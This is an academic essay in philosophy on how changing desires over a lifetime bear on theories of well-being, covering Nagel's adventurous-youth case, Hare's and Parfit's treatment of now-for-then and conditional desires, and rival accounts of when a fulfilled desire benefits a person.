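# Changing preferences over a lifetime and which self's desires set a person's good

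## Why changing desires are a problem for theories of well-being

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person, as distinct from how admirable or useful it is. One large family of theories holds that well-being depends at least partly on the person's own attitudes, meaning what she wants, favours or cares about. These attitudes can change, and Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, uses a case from Thomas Nagel to show why that is a problem. A young woman leads an adventurous life and favours it over the quiet old age she expects. Decades later she is leading the quiet life and favours it over her earlier adventures. The problem is to say which period was better for her.

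Bykvist lists ordinary events that can reverse what someone cares about, including choosing a career, becoming a parent, falling ill, emigrating, and joining or leaving a religion. People bring some of these changes on themselves. Other people impose some of them, as when a family adopts a child. Some changes, such as growing old, just happen.

### The desire theory

Nagel's question arises most directly for the desire theory, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled, with stronger desires counting for more. Heathwood's survey of the view, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, ranks it among the leading theories of well-being and traces much of its rise to economics. Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, which they measured indirectly through desires, as shown by what people will pay.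 Later economists dropped the appeal to states of consciousness and relied on desires alone. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of a person's good "can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

Desire theories of well-being get much of their appeal from the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is good for a person must connect with what she would find to some degree compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will. Wanting something is the plainest way of finding it attractive, so the principle leads naturally to the view that a person's good depends on her desires.

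The theory also accounts fairly well for goods that seem unrelated to desire. Heathwood points out that almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they seem good for everyone. It is at least not obvious that they benefit the unusual person who wants neither. The theory has an anti-paternalist appeal as well. Thoma (2020) describes an ambition among economists to avoid imposing their own idea of what is good for a person, and reports that philosophers of economics have sometimes traced it to the view that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her.

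On standard desire theories, a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. The unrestricted theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. Some desire theorists agree with him and count only fulfilments of which the person is aware. But this restriction has the awkward implication that a spouse's undiscovered affair does no harm to someone who desperately wanted a faithful marriage.

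Nagel's case is hard in large part because fulfilling a desire is different from feeling satisfied. If well-being were just a feeling of satisfaction, we could check how the woman felt at twenty-five and at seventy-five, and her opinion of the other period would matter only if it affected her mood. But fulfilment is a relation between a desire and an event, and the two can be fifty years apart. At twenty-five she can want never to end up in a quiet cottage, and the cottage can frustrate that desire long after she has forgotten having it. Requiring her to be aware of the event would not rule out every such case, because at seventy-five she is aware of the youth she now thinks little of.

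### Two questions about a life, and the two times of a desire

Nagel's question concerns temporal well-being, which is how well a person is doing at or during a particular time. Lifetime well-being is how good her whole life is for her. Philosophers disagree about whether lifetime well-being is just the sum of temporal well-being over all the times in the life. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* gives a well-known argument that it is not. Most of us would prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse. If asked why, we would say that improvement is better than decline, other things being equal, and probably not that the best retirement beats the best childhood. This preference is about the trend of a life, which a sum leaves out.

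If Velleman is right, how good a life is depends a good deal on whether it is improving or declining, which remains unsettled in Nagel's case.

Evaluating a whole life raises a similar difficulty. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a man who sets himself goals in his youth and attains every one of them. In old age he looks back with disgust, convinced that he wasted his youth on vain pursuits. Bricker wants to judge how prudently the man lived using only the man's own concept of the good, but the man has had two such concepts, and his life went well by the first but not by the second. Bricker thinks that neither the man's youthful view nor his later one is acceptable on its own as an overall evaluation.

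Both cases depend on the distinction between the time at which someone holds a desire and the time the desire is about. For a wish for tea now, the two times are the same. They differ for a twenty-five-year-old's wish about her retirement (a now-for-then desire) and for a pensioner's regret about her youth. Because the times can differ, one person can have conflicting attitudes toward a single event. She may now want something to happen that she did not want in the past and will later wish had not happened. Richard Brandt, whom Heathwood quotes, called this the fundamental difficulty for the desire theory.

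### The attitude matrix

Bykvist's attitude matrix is a way of keeping the two times apart. Each row stands for a time at which the person holds attitudes, and each column for a time those attitudes are about. Positive numbers stand for favouring, negative numbers for disfavouring, and zero for a neutral attitude. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, fills in the matrix for Nagel's case like this:

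| | About youth | About old age |
|---|---|---|
| **Held in youth (earlier self)** | 10 | −5 |
| **Held in old age (later self)** | −3 | 7 |

In the top row, the earlier self strongly favours her adventurous youth and disfavours the quiet old age ahead of her. In the bottom row, the later self favours old age and mildly disfavours the youth behind her. Each column shows every attitude she ever has towards one period, so youth gets a 10 from the earlier self and a −3 from the later one. "Selves" here is shorthand for one person at different times. Neither Bykvist nor Moreno means that a person is literally made up of several people.

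Moreno explains why it is easy to confuse the time when someone holds an attitude with the time the attitude is about. Suppose someone receives a watch when she is young and keeps it for life, while her feelings about it change. Nobody would confuse the watch with the years in which she likes it. In Nagel's case, though, youth is both a time when the woman holds attitudes and one of the things she holds attitudes about.

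Nagel's story fixes only the order of the numbers within each row of the table, since the earlier self prefers youth and the later self prefers old age. Moreno added the rest. Bykvist's own version has 4 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row, so each self favours both periods but favours her own more. With Moreno's negative numbers, each self dislikes the other's period. Both versions fit the story. Using numbers also suggests that we can compare strengths across time, as if we could know that 10 at twenty-five is stronger favouring than 7 at seventy-five. Bykvist's model assumes that such comparisons make sense, but he says that most of his discussion needs only the order of the numbers.

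He also makes the simplifying assumptions that the two periods last equally long and that the person's attitudes, which are towards things for their own sake, stay constant within each. More importantly, he assumes that her attitudes at the two times are equally rational, informed and autonomous, and that she is not in conflict with herself at either time. We therefore can't dismiss the young woman as naive or the old one as senile, and must find some other reason for counting one cell of the table towards her well-being and leaving out another.

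### Why not let each time have its own answer?

One response is to refuse to choose. The adventurous period is better for her relative to her youth, and the quiet period is better relative to her old age. These claims do not contradict each other, so the conflict seems to disappear.

The problem becomes clear when we ask whether her life is improving. If she asks at twenty-five whether things will be better for her at seventy-five, the answer is no, but if she asks at seventy-five whether things are better than they were at twenty-five, the answer is yes. Both questions compare the same two periods of her life, and what each period contains has not changed. Bykvist calls this a big drawback because we can no longer say whether she is better or worse off now than in the past.

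A relativist could consistently reply that there is no further fact to be had. But that gives up one of the main things we want a notion of well-being for, which is telling whether someone is doing better than she used to. There is also a question about what the relative statements mean, which Bykvist (2007) raises in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* about a person whose preferences depend on which of several possible lives she leads. It applies equally well to times. If "better relative to her youth" just means that she favoured it more in her youth, we already knew that from the top row of the table. We wanted to know which period was simply better for her. Bykvist treats relativising as a last resort, and I see no reason to treat it more favourably while other rules remain untried.

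### Why better-informed desires change too

Many desire theorists already correct people's desires before counting them. Heathwood imagines someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual remedy is to count the desires he would have if he knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. Perhaps the same remedy would help with Nagel's case, if the woman's earlier and later selves would no longer disagree once they both knew everything.

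The woman's younger and older selves might disagree less if both were fully informed. If at twenty-five she dreads old age because she pictures it as lonely, but she will in fact have plenty of friends, full information would remove the dread, and the −5 in the table might rise. Idealisation can therefore remove conflicts that rest on mistakes, but it has no obvious way of removing the others. Even if both selves knew everything about her life, including what danger and calm feel like from the inside, the young woman may still want the danger. This is because what people would want if they were well informed depends on what they are like, and what she is like has changed between the two ages.

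For Harsanyi, the desires that count are those a person would have if they were fully informed about the relevant empirical facts and reasoned rationally. Bykvist objects that these desires depend on the person's psychological make-up, so they can change when it does. Anyone who hopes that ideal desires will always converge has to show that idealising would cancel out even drastic changes of personality, which is hard to show.

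Telling people what their attitudes will be later does not always resolve conflicts between their desires at different times. A young woman who objects to a quiet old age only because she expects to be miserable might drop her objection once she learns that she will love it. But people also have personal ideals, and they do not always want an ideal to lapse when they stop caring about it.

A more drastic move is to define ideal desires so that they can't conflict. We might say that a person's ideal desires are the ones she would have if she cared only about what is objectively valuable, and cared about each thing in proportion to its value. These desires would be stable, but objective value would determine what is good for her, and her desires would merely match it. Bykvist therefore calls them an idle wheel, and a theory that relies on them is a desire theory in name only.

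### Theories that count more than desires

Hybrid theories base a person's good partly on her attitude towards what is in her life and partly on something steadier, the objective worth of those things. On one common version, her good consists of worthwhile things that she endorses.

Hybrid theories face this problem too, because they give some weight to attitudes, which can change. Suppose that the adventurous period and the quiet period are equally worthwhile. Some hybrid theorists would let the woman's preferences break the tie, but she had one preference at twenty-five and the opposite one at seventy-five, so we still have to decide which one counts. Bykvist makes this argument in his 2007 paper about a choice between marrying and staying single, but it applies to other choices as well. The problem also arises without ties. If endorsement is needed before a worthwhile thing counts in full,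 we must still decide whether a youth that she endorsed at the time and now disowns has been endorsed. Bykvist thinks that hybrid views have much in their favor, but he argues that any theory which gives attitudes some weight has to say when the attitudes must be held.

Hedonists can avoid the question. They hold that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so they can compare how pleasant the two periods were and ignore what the woman thought of one while living in the other. Her youthful dread of old age counts only against her youth, and only if it made her youth unpleasant. But hedonism implies that nothing matters to her good except how her life feels from the inside. Many people reject this view because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experiences one likes while one lies in a tank. Heathwood adds that someone who knows pleasure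 well and wants other things more is plausibly better off getting those other things.

Hedonism may not fully avoid the problem either. On some accounts, an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants to be having it, and hedonism of that sort may collapse into a desire theory. Appealing to happiness instead of pleasure can raise a similar problem. *Happiness in a Flux?* (Bykvist 2010) considers the view that how happy someone is depends partly on her standards. A woman might judge life as a parent better if she became a parent, and judge childless life better if she did not. We would then have to decide which standards determine her happiness, and Bykvist argues that some seemingly harmless answers lead to inconsistency.

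Objective-list theorists avoid the problem more thoroughly. They hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. To compare the two periods, they need only ask how much of these things each contained, and changes in her desires don't affect the answer. But Railton's principle was meant to rule out this theory. On this view, if the quiet years held more knowledge and deeper friendships, they were better for her, even if she cared for neither and spent the whole time wishing she were back at sea.

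## Now-for-then desires and desires that expect to last

In Moreno's numbers for Nagel's case, the woman at twenty-five rates her quiet old age at −5. That rating could reflect very different attitudes. She may oppose living quietly at seventy-five, whatever she thinks by then. She may oppose it only because she assumes she will still hate quiet. Or she may have no desire about her old age, and mean only that a quiet life would bore her now. Only the first attitude really conflicts with that of her later self, who loves the quiet life.

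### Hare's three kinds of preference

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare sorted preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. A now-for-now preference is one the person has now about the present. A then-for-then preference is one the person has at another time about that same time. A now-for-then preference is one the person has now about another time. *Logic, Fact and Representation*, Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen's study of Hare, illustrates all three with a smoker. He wants a cigarette now, and he knows from experience that he will want another in an hour. But he would also prefer, now, to have the willpower to refuse it then. This now-for-then preference conflicts with his then-for-then preference for the same cigarette.

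Hare sides with the later preference. His "requirement of prudence" is that each of us should now have an overriding preference that "our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences" be satisfied as fully as possible. This leaves out now-for-then preferences, so it is imprudent to satisfy one at the expense of a then-for-then preference. On this view, the woman in Nagel's case should plan with the 10 and the 7 on the diagonal of the table and ignore the −5. The smoker's present resolve doesn't count in itself either, but it doesn't follow that he should smoke, since he will have plenty of later preferences about his lungs, and those count.

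Hare justified the requirement as a simplifying assumption. He was defending a kind of utilitarianism in which preferences count in proportion to their strength, and Richard Brandt had asked whether their duration should matter too, so that a sadistic wish lasting an hour would count only 1/720 as much as one lasting a month. Leaving out now-for-then preferences let Hare avoid that complication. He later said more than once that he could do without the requirement. He gave a more substantial reason for it in his replies to critics. Utilitarians want to maximise a person's utility over time, and satisfying a present preference can frustrate a greater one later.

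Critics thought the simplification was not worth its drawbacks. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. Ingmar Persson objected in 1983 that the later preference may rest on worse beliefs than the present one. Suppose a woman now prefers that she take a taxi home after an evening's drinking, but knows that by then she will think she is fit to drive and will want to. It would be strange to call it prudent to favour the drunk preference because it is the one she will have at the time.

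Hare could answer that he counts only preferences that would survive exposure to logic and the facts, which the wish to drive would not. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this reply does not solve the underlying problem. Whether a preference survives depends on what the person is like, and people change. Someone may expect to grow so suspicious of doctors that no evidence would then shake his wish to avoid them. That wish would pass Hare's test when the time came, but he can still see now that acting on it would be bad.

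A different objection concerns ideals. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) borrows another of Nagel's examples, a young man who values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Parfit uses the example against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to all his present and future desires. On that theory, the young man should hesitate to sign a petition that might embarrass his more conservative middle-aged self. Parfit replies that nobody can rationally give values he now finds contemptible the same weight as values he now accepts. If that is right, the objection is even stronger against Hare's requirement, which gives the young man's present ideals for his middle age no weight at all.

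### Desires that are conditional on their own persistence

Still, ignoring now-for-then preferences often seems right. If a man wanted last week to go swimming tonight, but tonight he doesn't feel like it, few people would think he should swim just because he wanted to last week. Parfit has a good explanation, which is that some desires are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still wants to swim then.

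Parfit expects that desires are often conditional on their own persistence when we think their fulfilment will satisfy us or their frustration will distress us. Once such a desire has gone, getting the thing brings no satisfaction and missing it brings no distress, so there is little reason to want it whether or not the desire lasts. Other desires lack this condition. Parfit imagines a stranger on a train who tells him about her life's ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares by then. Desires about what happens after one's death are a clearer case. A person who expects no afterlife can't make them conditional on still having them when the time comes, because she believes she won't have them then.

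This suggests a test, which Parfit applies in one of his examples. A desire about a later time is unconditional if you would want the thing for that time even knowing that you would no longer care about it then.

A woman books a table for next month at a restaurant she loves. She would cancel if she learned that by then she would no longer enjoy the food at all, so her desire for the meal is conditional on her still enjoying it. She might keep the booking to see her friends, but in that case her unconditional desire is for their company.

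A desire to live abroad in ten years' time is harder to classify, because two people could describe it in the same words but disagree about whether they would still want to go if they lost interest. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes Gary, who at twenty-one loves Japanese culture and joins a Japanese company in the hope of a posting there. By his late twenties he has lost interest, and at thirty the company sends him to Japan for two years. If asked at twenty-one whether he would want to go even if Japan no longer interested him, Gary would probably have said no. Another young man might want to live abroad because he is afraid of settling into a comfortable life at home. He would say yes, because losing the desire is what he fears.

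A commitment to a cause is usually unconditional. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice from destruction, with regular payments to a preservation fund. His two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. He asks himself whether he wants these things even if he later stops wanting them, and the answer is yes. This question tests only his desires. If he has also promised the fund his money, the promise gives him a separate reason to keep paying, whatever he had wanted.

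The test applies to someone who stops caring about the thing, not someone who comes to hate it. Choo stipulates that Gary ends up neutral about Japan, because a posting he dreaded would frustrate a new desire as well as fulfilling an old one. The reason for no longer caring also matters. Someone might want to go on supporting a charity if he had merely grown lazy, but not if he had discovered that it was a fraud. His desire is then conditional on something other than its own persistence.

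### What happens when a conditional desire goes

If Gary's desire at twenty-one is conditional, there are four ways things could turn out when he is thirty:

| | Lives in Japan | Does not live in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **Still wants to** | Fulfilled | Frustrated |
| **No longer wants to** | Void | Void |

In the bottom row, Gary's desire is neither fulfilled nor frustrated, just as a bet on a race that never takes place is neither won nor lost. We should not read his desire as a wish for the truth of the sentence "if I still want to live in Japan, I do". On the usual logical reading, that sentence is true whenever he doesn't want to live there, so he could fulfil his desire just by losing interest in living there, which would be an absurdly easy way to benefit.

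Suppose the young woman's aversion to a quiet old age, the −5 in the table, is conditional on its own persistence. If she still hates quiet at seventy-five, her earlier and later selves agree. If she has come to love it, her earlier aversion no longer counts and the −5 drops out. Either way, the two selves have no conflict about her old age. This also explains why Hare's requirement so often gives sensible advice. If a conditional desire persists, a then-for-then preference will take its place, and if it doesn't persist, it no longer counts.

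The remaining case is an unconditional desire about a time when the person will no longer have it. Suppose some new passion takes hold of Parfit's donor and he stops caring about Venice. His old desire was never void, because he wanted Venice saved whether or not he would still care. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, is unconvinced by the claim that a desire can't be fulfilled once nobody has it. That claim might rest on the idea that fulfilment is a relation and one side of it no longer exists. But people say that they want to give money to Oxfam later, even if by then they have become too selfish to want to, and we understand perfectly well that the money has to reach Oxfam for that desire to be fulfilled.

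Whether this benefits the donor is a separate question. H. E. Baber, a desire theorist, holds that fulfilling lost desires of this kind adds to a person's well-being, while the University of Oxford's *Past Desires and Well-being* argues that desire theorists have to deny it.

### Could every desire about the future be conditional?

The possibility that no such desires exist threatens Choo's use of Gary's case, so he considers it. He thinks that living in Japan does Gary no good, and he takes this as evidence for his own theory of timing, on which nobody benefits from getting what they only used to want. An objector can say that Gary's desire was conditional on its lasting. In that case it was never fulfilled, every theory implies that he gained nothing, and the case supports none of them over the others.

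Choo replies with a dilemma. If all desires about the future are conditional, then no such desire can be fulfilled once the person has lost it, so nobody benefits in such cases, as his theory implies. If some are unconditional, then we can stipulate that Gary's was one of them, and Choo says it still seems that Gary doesn't benefit.

Choo leans towards thinking that some now-for-then desires are unconditional, and he gives a good example. Because he loves his wife, he wants to take care of her when he is old, whether or not he wants to then. He contrasts this with a reviewer's example of hoping that one will still desire peace and equality in old age. That hope is about one's future desires, so it would show only that desires of that kind can be unconditional, whereas Choo's desire is about taking care of someone.

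The weak point in the dilemma is the stipulation about Gary. It is hard to imagine wanting to live in Japan at thirty even if we no longer care about it by then, and when we try, we may just imagine the ordinary conditional desire instead. Our sense that Gary gains nothing would then be weak evidence about unconditional desires. Choo's marriage example would be a fairer test, and it is much less obvious that a man who does care for his wife in old age, as he once resolved to, gets nothing from it. Choo reports that not everyone he asked shared his intuitions.

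Philosophers also disagree about how common unconditional desires are. Parfit says that countless desires are like his wish for the stranger's success. Hajdin suggests that one could argue that genuine now-for-then preferences are extremely rare, and that most apparent ones are misleading expressions of something else. Both offer only examples, and these differ in kind. Parfit's are mostly about other people and causes, where it is natural to want a thing regardless of one's own later interest. This is less natural with meals and holidays. The difference matters for theories of well-being because some desire theorists count only desires about the person's own life. On their view, Parfit's wish to be one of the saviours of Venice is relevant to how well his life goes, but his wish for the stranger's success is not.

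### Caring about another time, or imagining it as now

Moreno describes another way in which an apparent conflict can turn out not to be real. A woman receives a watch when she is young, then loses it, and receives a ring only when she is old. Moreno gives the watch and the ring the numbers that youth and old age had in Nagel's case, so the young woman rates the ring at −5. But she doesn't have the ring, so it is unclear what her −5 means.

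The −5 might mean that the young woman would dislike the ring if she had it now. Moreno calls this a counterfactual attitude. Since she has no ring, nothing is happening that she dislikes, and she may be quite happy for her older self to wear one. The two selves need not disagree, because their attitudes concern different situations. Or the −5 might mean that she now objects to owning a ring when she is old. This is a diachronic attitude, one about another time, and here the two selves do conflict.

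Moreno's other example is someone who loves grapes and knows that she will dislike them in old age. If she rates grapes in old age highly, she is most likely thinking of how nice they would be now and doesn't care whether her older self gets any. Moreno suspects that we often read cases like Nagel's this way without noticing, and that this is why it can seem so natural to let each self decide about her own time. Her suggestion fits well with Hajdin's, though she too offers it as a likely account of our intuitions, not an empirical finding.

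Counterfactual attitudes are easy to confuse with conditional desires, since neither conflicts with what the person later wants. The difference shows in what people do. The woman who booked the restaurant was acting on a real desire about next month, and she would be annoyed to hear that the restaurant had closed. The grape lover makes no arrangements for her old age, because she has no desire about it to act on.

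### Desires about the past

The −3 in Nagel's case represents a desire in the other direction, which the woman has at seventy-five about her youth. Some people doubt that anyone can have desires about the past, since it sounds odd to say "I want to have gone to Venice last winter". Parfit thinks that only the language is odd. He imagines writing to ask forgiveness of a dying friend. A week later he doesn't know whether she is still alive, and he most wants her to get the letter before she dies. If she is already dead, we would normally say that he hopes she got it. But his state of mind is the same in both cases, and it makes no difference to him whether the events are past or still to come. He can't act on a desire about the past, but people can want things that no one could bring about. The Pythagoreans, for example, wanted the square root of two to be a rational number, which not even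 an omnipotent God could have arranged.

A desire about the past can be conditional on the person's having cared at the time, but not on its own persistence, because the event came before the desire. So the earlier test, reversed, is whether you want the thing to have happened even though you didn't care about it then. Choo's example is Helen, who loved karaoke at university but didn't care how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously, looks through old photographs, and wants to have sung well in those days. Her desire passes the test. A man who has grown to love olives, by contrast, probably doesn't wish he had eaten them at childhood parties, where he would have spat them out.

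Regret about something one did willingly always conflicts with what one wanted at the time. Rønnow-Rasmussen mentions wishing that one had not spent all one's money on the lottery yesterday, when one did want the tickets. Moreno accepts that regret about a difficult past is often genuine, though she doubts that it is usually as strong as the aversion people felt while living through it. If the woman in Nagel's case wishes she had not had her adventures, her −3 is a real attitude towards her youth. If she only means that so much adventure would exhaust her at seventy-five, she has nothing against having been adventurous at twenty-five.

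## When a fulfilled desire benefits the person

In January 2010 a man wants to climb Mount Everest at some point in 2012. During 2011 he loses the desire and comes to hate the idea, but in 2012 someone forces him up the mountain anyway. Dorsey, who describes this case in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (2013), asks whether the climb benefits the man and, if so, when. Suppose that in 2010 he wanted to climb in 2012 whether or not he still had the desire by then. The climb fulfills that desire, but only after he has lost it.

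Desire theorists have to say when a fulfilled desire benefits a person, which Choo calls the timing question. Hedonists and objective-list theorists have an easy answer for the goods they recognize, since a pleasure can benefit someone while she feels it and a friendship while she has it. Desire theorists have an easy answer when a desire and its object occur at the same time. Someone who wants coffee now and gets it now benefits now. The question is harder when the desire and its object are years apart.

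Harry Silverstein and Ben Bramble reject the question because they accept atemporalism, the view that things can be good for a person but never good for her at a time. Choo finds this hard to believe, because we ask people how their week went, and social scientists claim to track well-being from year to year. An atemporalist can still say that a whole life went well, but she has to explain away much ordinary talk and can't answer Nagel's question about whether youth or old age was better.

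### The rival answers

Dorsey answers that people benefit at the times when they have the desire. If the climb benefits the man at all, it benefits him in 2010, two years before it happens. Donald Bruckner, who defends the same answer for desires about the future, thinks backdated benefits are less strange than they sound. A shooting counts as a killing only if the victim dies, perhaps weeks later, so later events can determine what an earlier event was. Similarly, if Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be, it is already true in 2025 that she will get what she wants.

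Choo replies that in 1999 it was already true that Eve would one day want this and would get it, yet nobody thinks that her desire was fulfilled in 1999, before she had it. This raises the question of why a truth about the future can stand in for the pregnancy but not for the desire. Dorsey's reason for his view suggests an answer. The desire has to be present because nothing is good for someone at a time when she is indifferent to it, and no similar reason requires the pregnancy to be present. Choo's simpler objection, that in 2025 Eve does not have what she wants, is harder to answer.

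Richard Chappell's *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013) makes the time-of-desire view more natural by asking for whose sake the desired event should happen. Chappell doubts that benefits need a location in time. If they have one, he thinks the time is just that of the temporal stage of the person that benefits, which must be the stage that wanted the event. The climb would then be good for the man as he was in 2010. It could also be bad for him as he is in 2012, and Chappell accepts that such cases involve a real trade-off.

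H. E. Baber instead holds that the person benefits when the desired event happens, which is 2012 for the climb. Few philosophers defend this view, because it implies that a person can benefit before her birth or after her death, when some of the events she desires take place. Baber accepts that implication.

Eden Lin suggests that the person benefits at the time of the desire or the time of its object, whichever is later. He calls this view asymmetrism. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* (Forcehimes 2019) illustrates it with two cases. In the first, you gave a speech yesterday and thanked the host out of habit, without caring about it. This morning you wake up wanting to have thanked the host. If you benefit, you do so this morning. In the second, you want today for a journal to accept your paper tomorrow. The journal accepts it, but by then depression has sapped your desire.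 If you benefit, you do so tomorrow. Lin does not endorse asymmetrism. He argues only that it is the best option for desire theorists who think people can benefit even when a desire and its object don't overlap in time.

In *Desire satisfaction, death, and time* (2020), Duncan Purves combines the two times. Purves thinks that some benefits occur at a scattered time, just as a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays takes place at a time made up of both days. On this view, called fusionism, the climb benefits the man over 2010 and 2012 together, but not at either time alone.

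Concurrentists, who include Chris Heathwood, deny that the man benefits. They hold that a fulfilled desire benefits someone only while she has the desire and what she desires is the case. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, defends the view by noting that eating when full doesn't benefit someone just because she wants to eat at other times. Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, also thinks a form of concurrentism is the most promising option for desire theorists.

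On Choo's own view, no-future time-of-desire, people can benefit from the fulfilment of a desire about the past, and they do so while they have the desire. But they can't benefit from the fulfilment of a desire about the future if they no longer have that desire when the event happens.

The views disagree as follows about desires that don't overlap with their objects:

| View | Desire about the past | Desire about the future |
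|---|---|---|
| Time of desire | Benefit at the desire | Benefit at the desire |
| Time of object | Benefit at the event | Benefit at the event |
| Later time | Benefit at the desire | Benefit at the event |
| Fusion | Benefit at both times together | Benefit at both times together |
| Concurrentism | No benefit | No benefit |
| No-future time-of-desire | Benefit at the desire | No benefit |
| Atemporalism | Benefit at no time | Benefit at no time |

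### Helen's singing and Gary's posting

Choo tests these views on the cases of Helen and Gary. Suppose that Helen, at fifty, wants to have sung well at university, and that she did. Choo thinks that this benefits her, and that it benefits her at fifty because she had no such desire as a student. This counts against Baber, who has to place the benefit in Helen's student days, and against concurrentists, who have to deny that she benefits. Fusionists can say that she benefits, but only over her student days and her fifties together, which is not when we would naturally say the benefit occurs.

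Singing well might seem good for Helen because of what it brought her at the time, such as her friends' admiration. To rule this out, Choo compares two possible lives in which she sang equally well, but only in one does she later want to have sung well. He judges that she is better off in the life with the desire. This comparison is less helpful than he suggests. If he is right, a person can gain by coming to want something she has already done, even if she never finds out that she did it. Desire theorists have a similar problem with new desires about the present, but the comparison will hardly persuade those who don't find Helen's gain obvious.

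Gary wanted to live in Japan at twenty-one but had lost interest by the time he was posted there at thirty. Choo thinks that living there does him no good. Dorsey's view implies that he benefits at twenty-one, while Baber's view and the later-time view imply that he benefits at thirty. Only concurrentism and Choo's own view imply that he gains nothing. But as the discussion of conditional desires showed, it is hard to be sure that we are imagining an unconditional desire when we judge Gary's case.

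Choo's view is the only one that fits both of his judgements. But he admits that other philosophers have usually reported intuitions about only one kind of case, so it is unclear how many share both.

### Two conditions on benefiting at a time

Choo's other argument relies on the resonance constraint and Dorsey's synchronic version of it. The resonance constraint is Railton's idea that nothing is good for a person unless it engages some attitude of hers, and desire theorists generally accept it. On Dorsey's version, a person benefits at a time only if she has the relevant desire at that time. Otherwise something could be good for her at a time when she doesn't care about it, which the resonance constraint was supposed to prevent.

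The other principle, which Choo calls the all-conditions-met principle, is Lin's. Nobody receives a benefit at a given time unless all the necessary conditions for receiving it have been met by then. For example, someone whose university will approve her tenure next month doesn't have tenure now. Likewise, a fulfilled desire can't benefit someone until she has formed the desire and what she desires has happened.

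At fifty Helen meets both requirements, since she has the desire and the singing has already happened. Gary never meets both at once, because at twenty-one he has not been to Japan, and at thirty he doesn't want to be there. Choo concludes that we should expect the asymmetry in his theory. The time-of-desire view violates Lin's principle, the later-time view violates Dorsey's, and the time-of-object view violates both.

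Purves claims that fusionism satisfies both principles, because the desire and its object both exist at the combined time. Choo doubts that Gary has the desire at that time, and compares him to someone who enjoyed only the first half of a football match and so didn't enjoy himself over the two halves together. If the combined time did take on the properties of its parts, Gary would at that time both want and not want to live in Japan.

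This argument establishes less than Choo wants. The two principles are about when people benefit. They imply that Gary benefits at no particular time, but not that he doesn't benefit. Dorsey describes a view he calls "concurrentism lite", on which people do benefit from fulfilled desires about the future, but not at any particular time. Choo finds it odd that a benefit would have no time when the desire and its object both have one, and that only desires about the future would produce such benefits. The second oddity disappears if desires about the past produce them too, and Bykvist defends a theory on which they do.

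### Concurrentism or Choo's view?

Concurrentism also satisfies both principles, so Choo needs other reasons to reject it. One is Helen's case, and the other is an argument about distance. Suppose his wife is an astronaut on the moon, and he wants her not to cheat on him there. Desire theorists agree that if she does, it is bad for him despite the distance. If distance in space doesn't prevent an event from affecting someone's well-being, he sees no reason why distance in time should.

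Ben Bradley once used a similar argument but now rejects it. He points out that we have a notion of how well someone is doing at a time, but not of how well she is doing at a place. Choo answers that this confuses the question of whether benefits have a location with the question of whether an event can benefit someone from a distance. We accept that an event far away in space can benefit someone without having any view about where the benefit is.

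Concurrentists can take Bradley's point further. To say how well a week is going for someone is to say something about that week. If Choo's wife cheats on him this week, that is one of the week's events, wherever it happens. But Helen's singing at twenty is not an event of any week in her fifties, and it would be strange to tell her at fifty that this week has been better than she realised because of songs she sang thirty years ago. So there is a reason for temporal well-being to be sensitive to distance in time that doesn't apply to distance in space.

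Lin formulates a principle that fits this reply: a person benefits from an event only if she wanted it when it happened. Choo objects that the resonance constraint doesn't support this principle, because people can care now about past and future events. They can, but a concurrentist can base the principle on what it means for a time to go well. She can then explain the intuition about Helen by saying that Helen's life went better because she sang well, though no part of it did. But she must then give up the stricter claim that Helen gains nothing at all. Dorsey also objects that a large share of benefits would then belong to no time, which he thinks limits temporal well-being too much.

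Forrester describes a case that is hard for the time-of-desire view. A woman lives in the city until she is forty and in the country afterwards. In the city she always wants to live in the country, and in the country she always wants to live in the city. If a desire is fulfilled as long as the desired thing happens at some time, both of her desires are fulfilled, and the time-of-desire view implies that she benefits throughout. But she never has what she wants while she wants it, and it seems clear that she never benefits.

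Dorsey could reply that she wanted to live in the country *then*, and didn't, so her desire was frustrated. Forrester accepts that adding a date to a desire makes a difference. If "I live in Japan in 2030" is true at every time or at none, then it is already true when Gary wants it, and concurrentism itself implies that he benefits at twenty-one. So anyone who uses concurrentism to deny that Gary benefits must hold that what he wants doesn't obtain until he is living in Japan. Choo holds this too, and says that people who want something to happen usually want the event, not the present truth of a sentence about it.

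### How much benefit, and for how long

The later-time view also has a problem with how much people benefit. Desire theorists normally think that the benefit is proportional to the strength of the desire. Forrester writes this as b(t) = s(t), where b(t) is the benefit at a time and s(t) is the strength of the desire at that time. Having no desire is the same as having one of strength zero, so at thirty, when the strength of Gary's desire is zero, his benefit should be zero too. But the later-time and time-of-object views both imply that it is positive.

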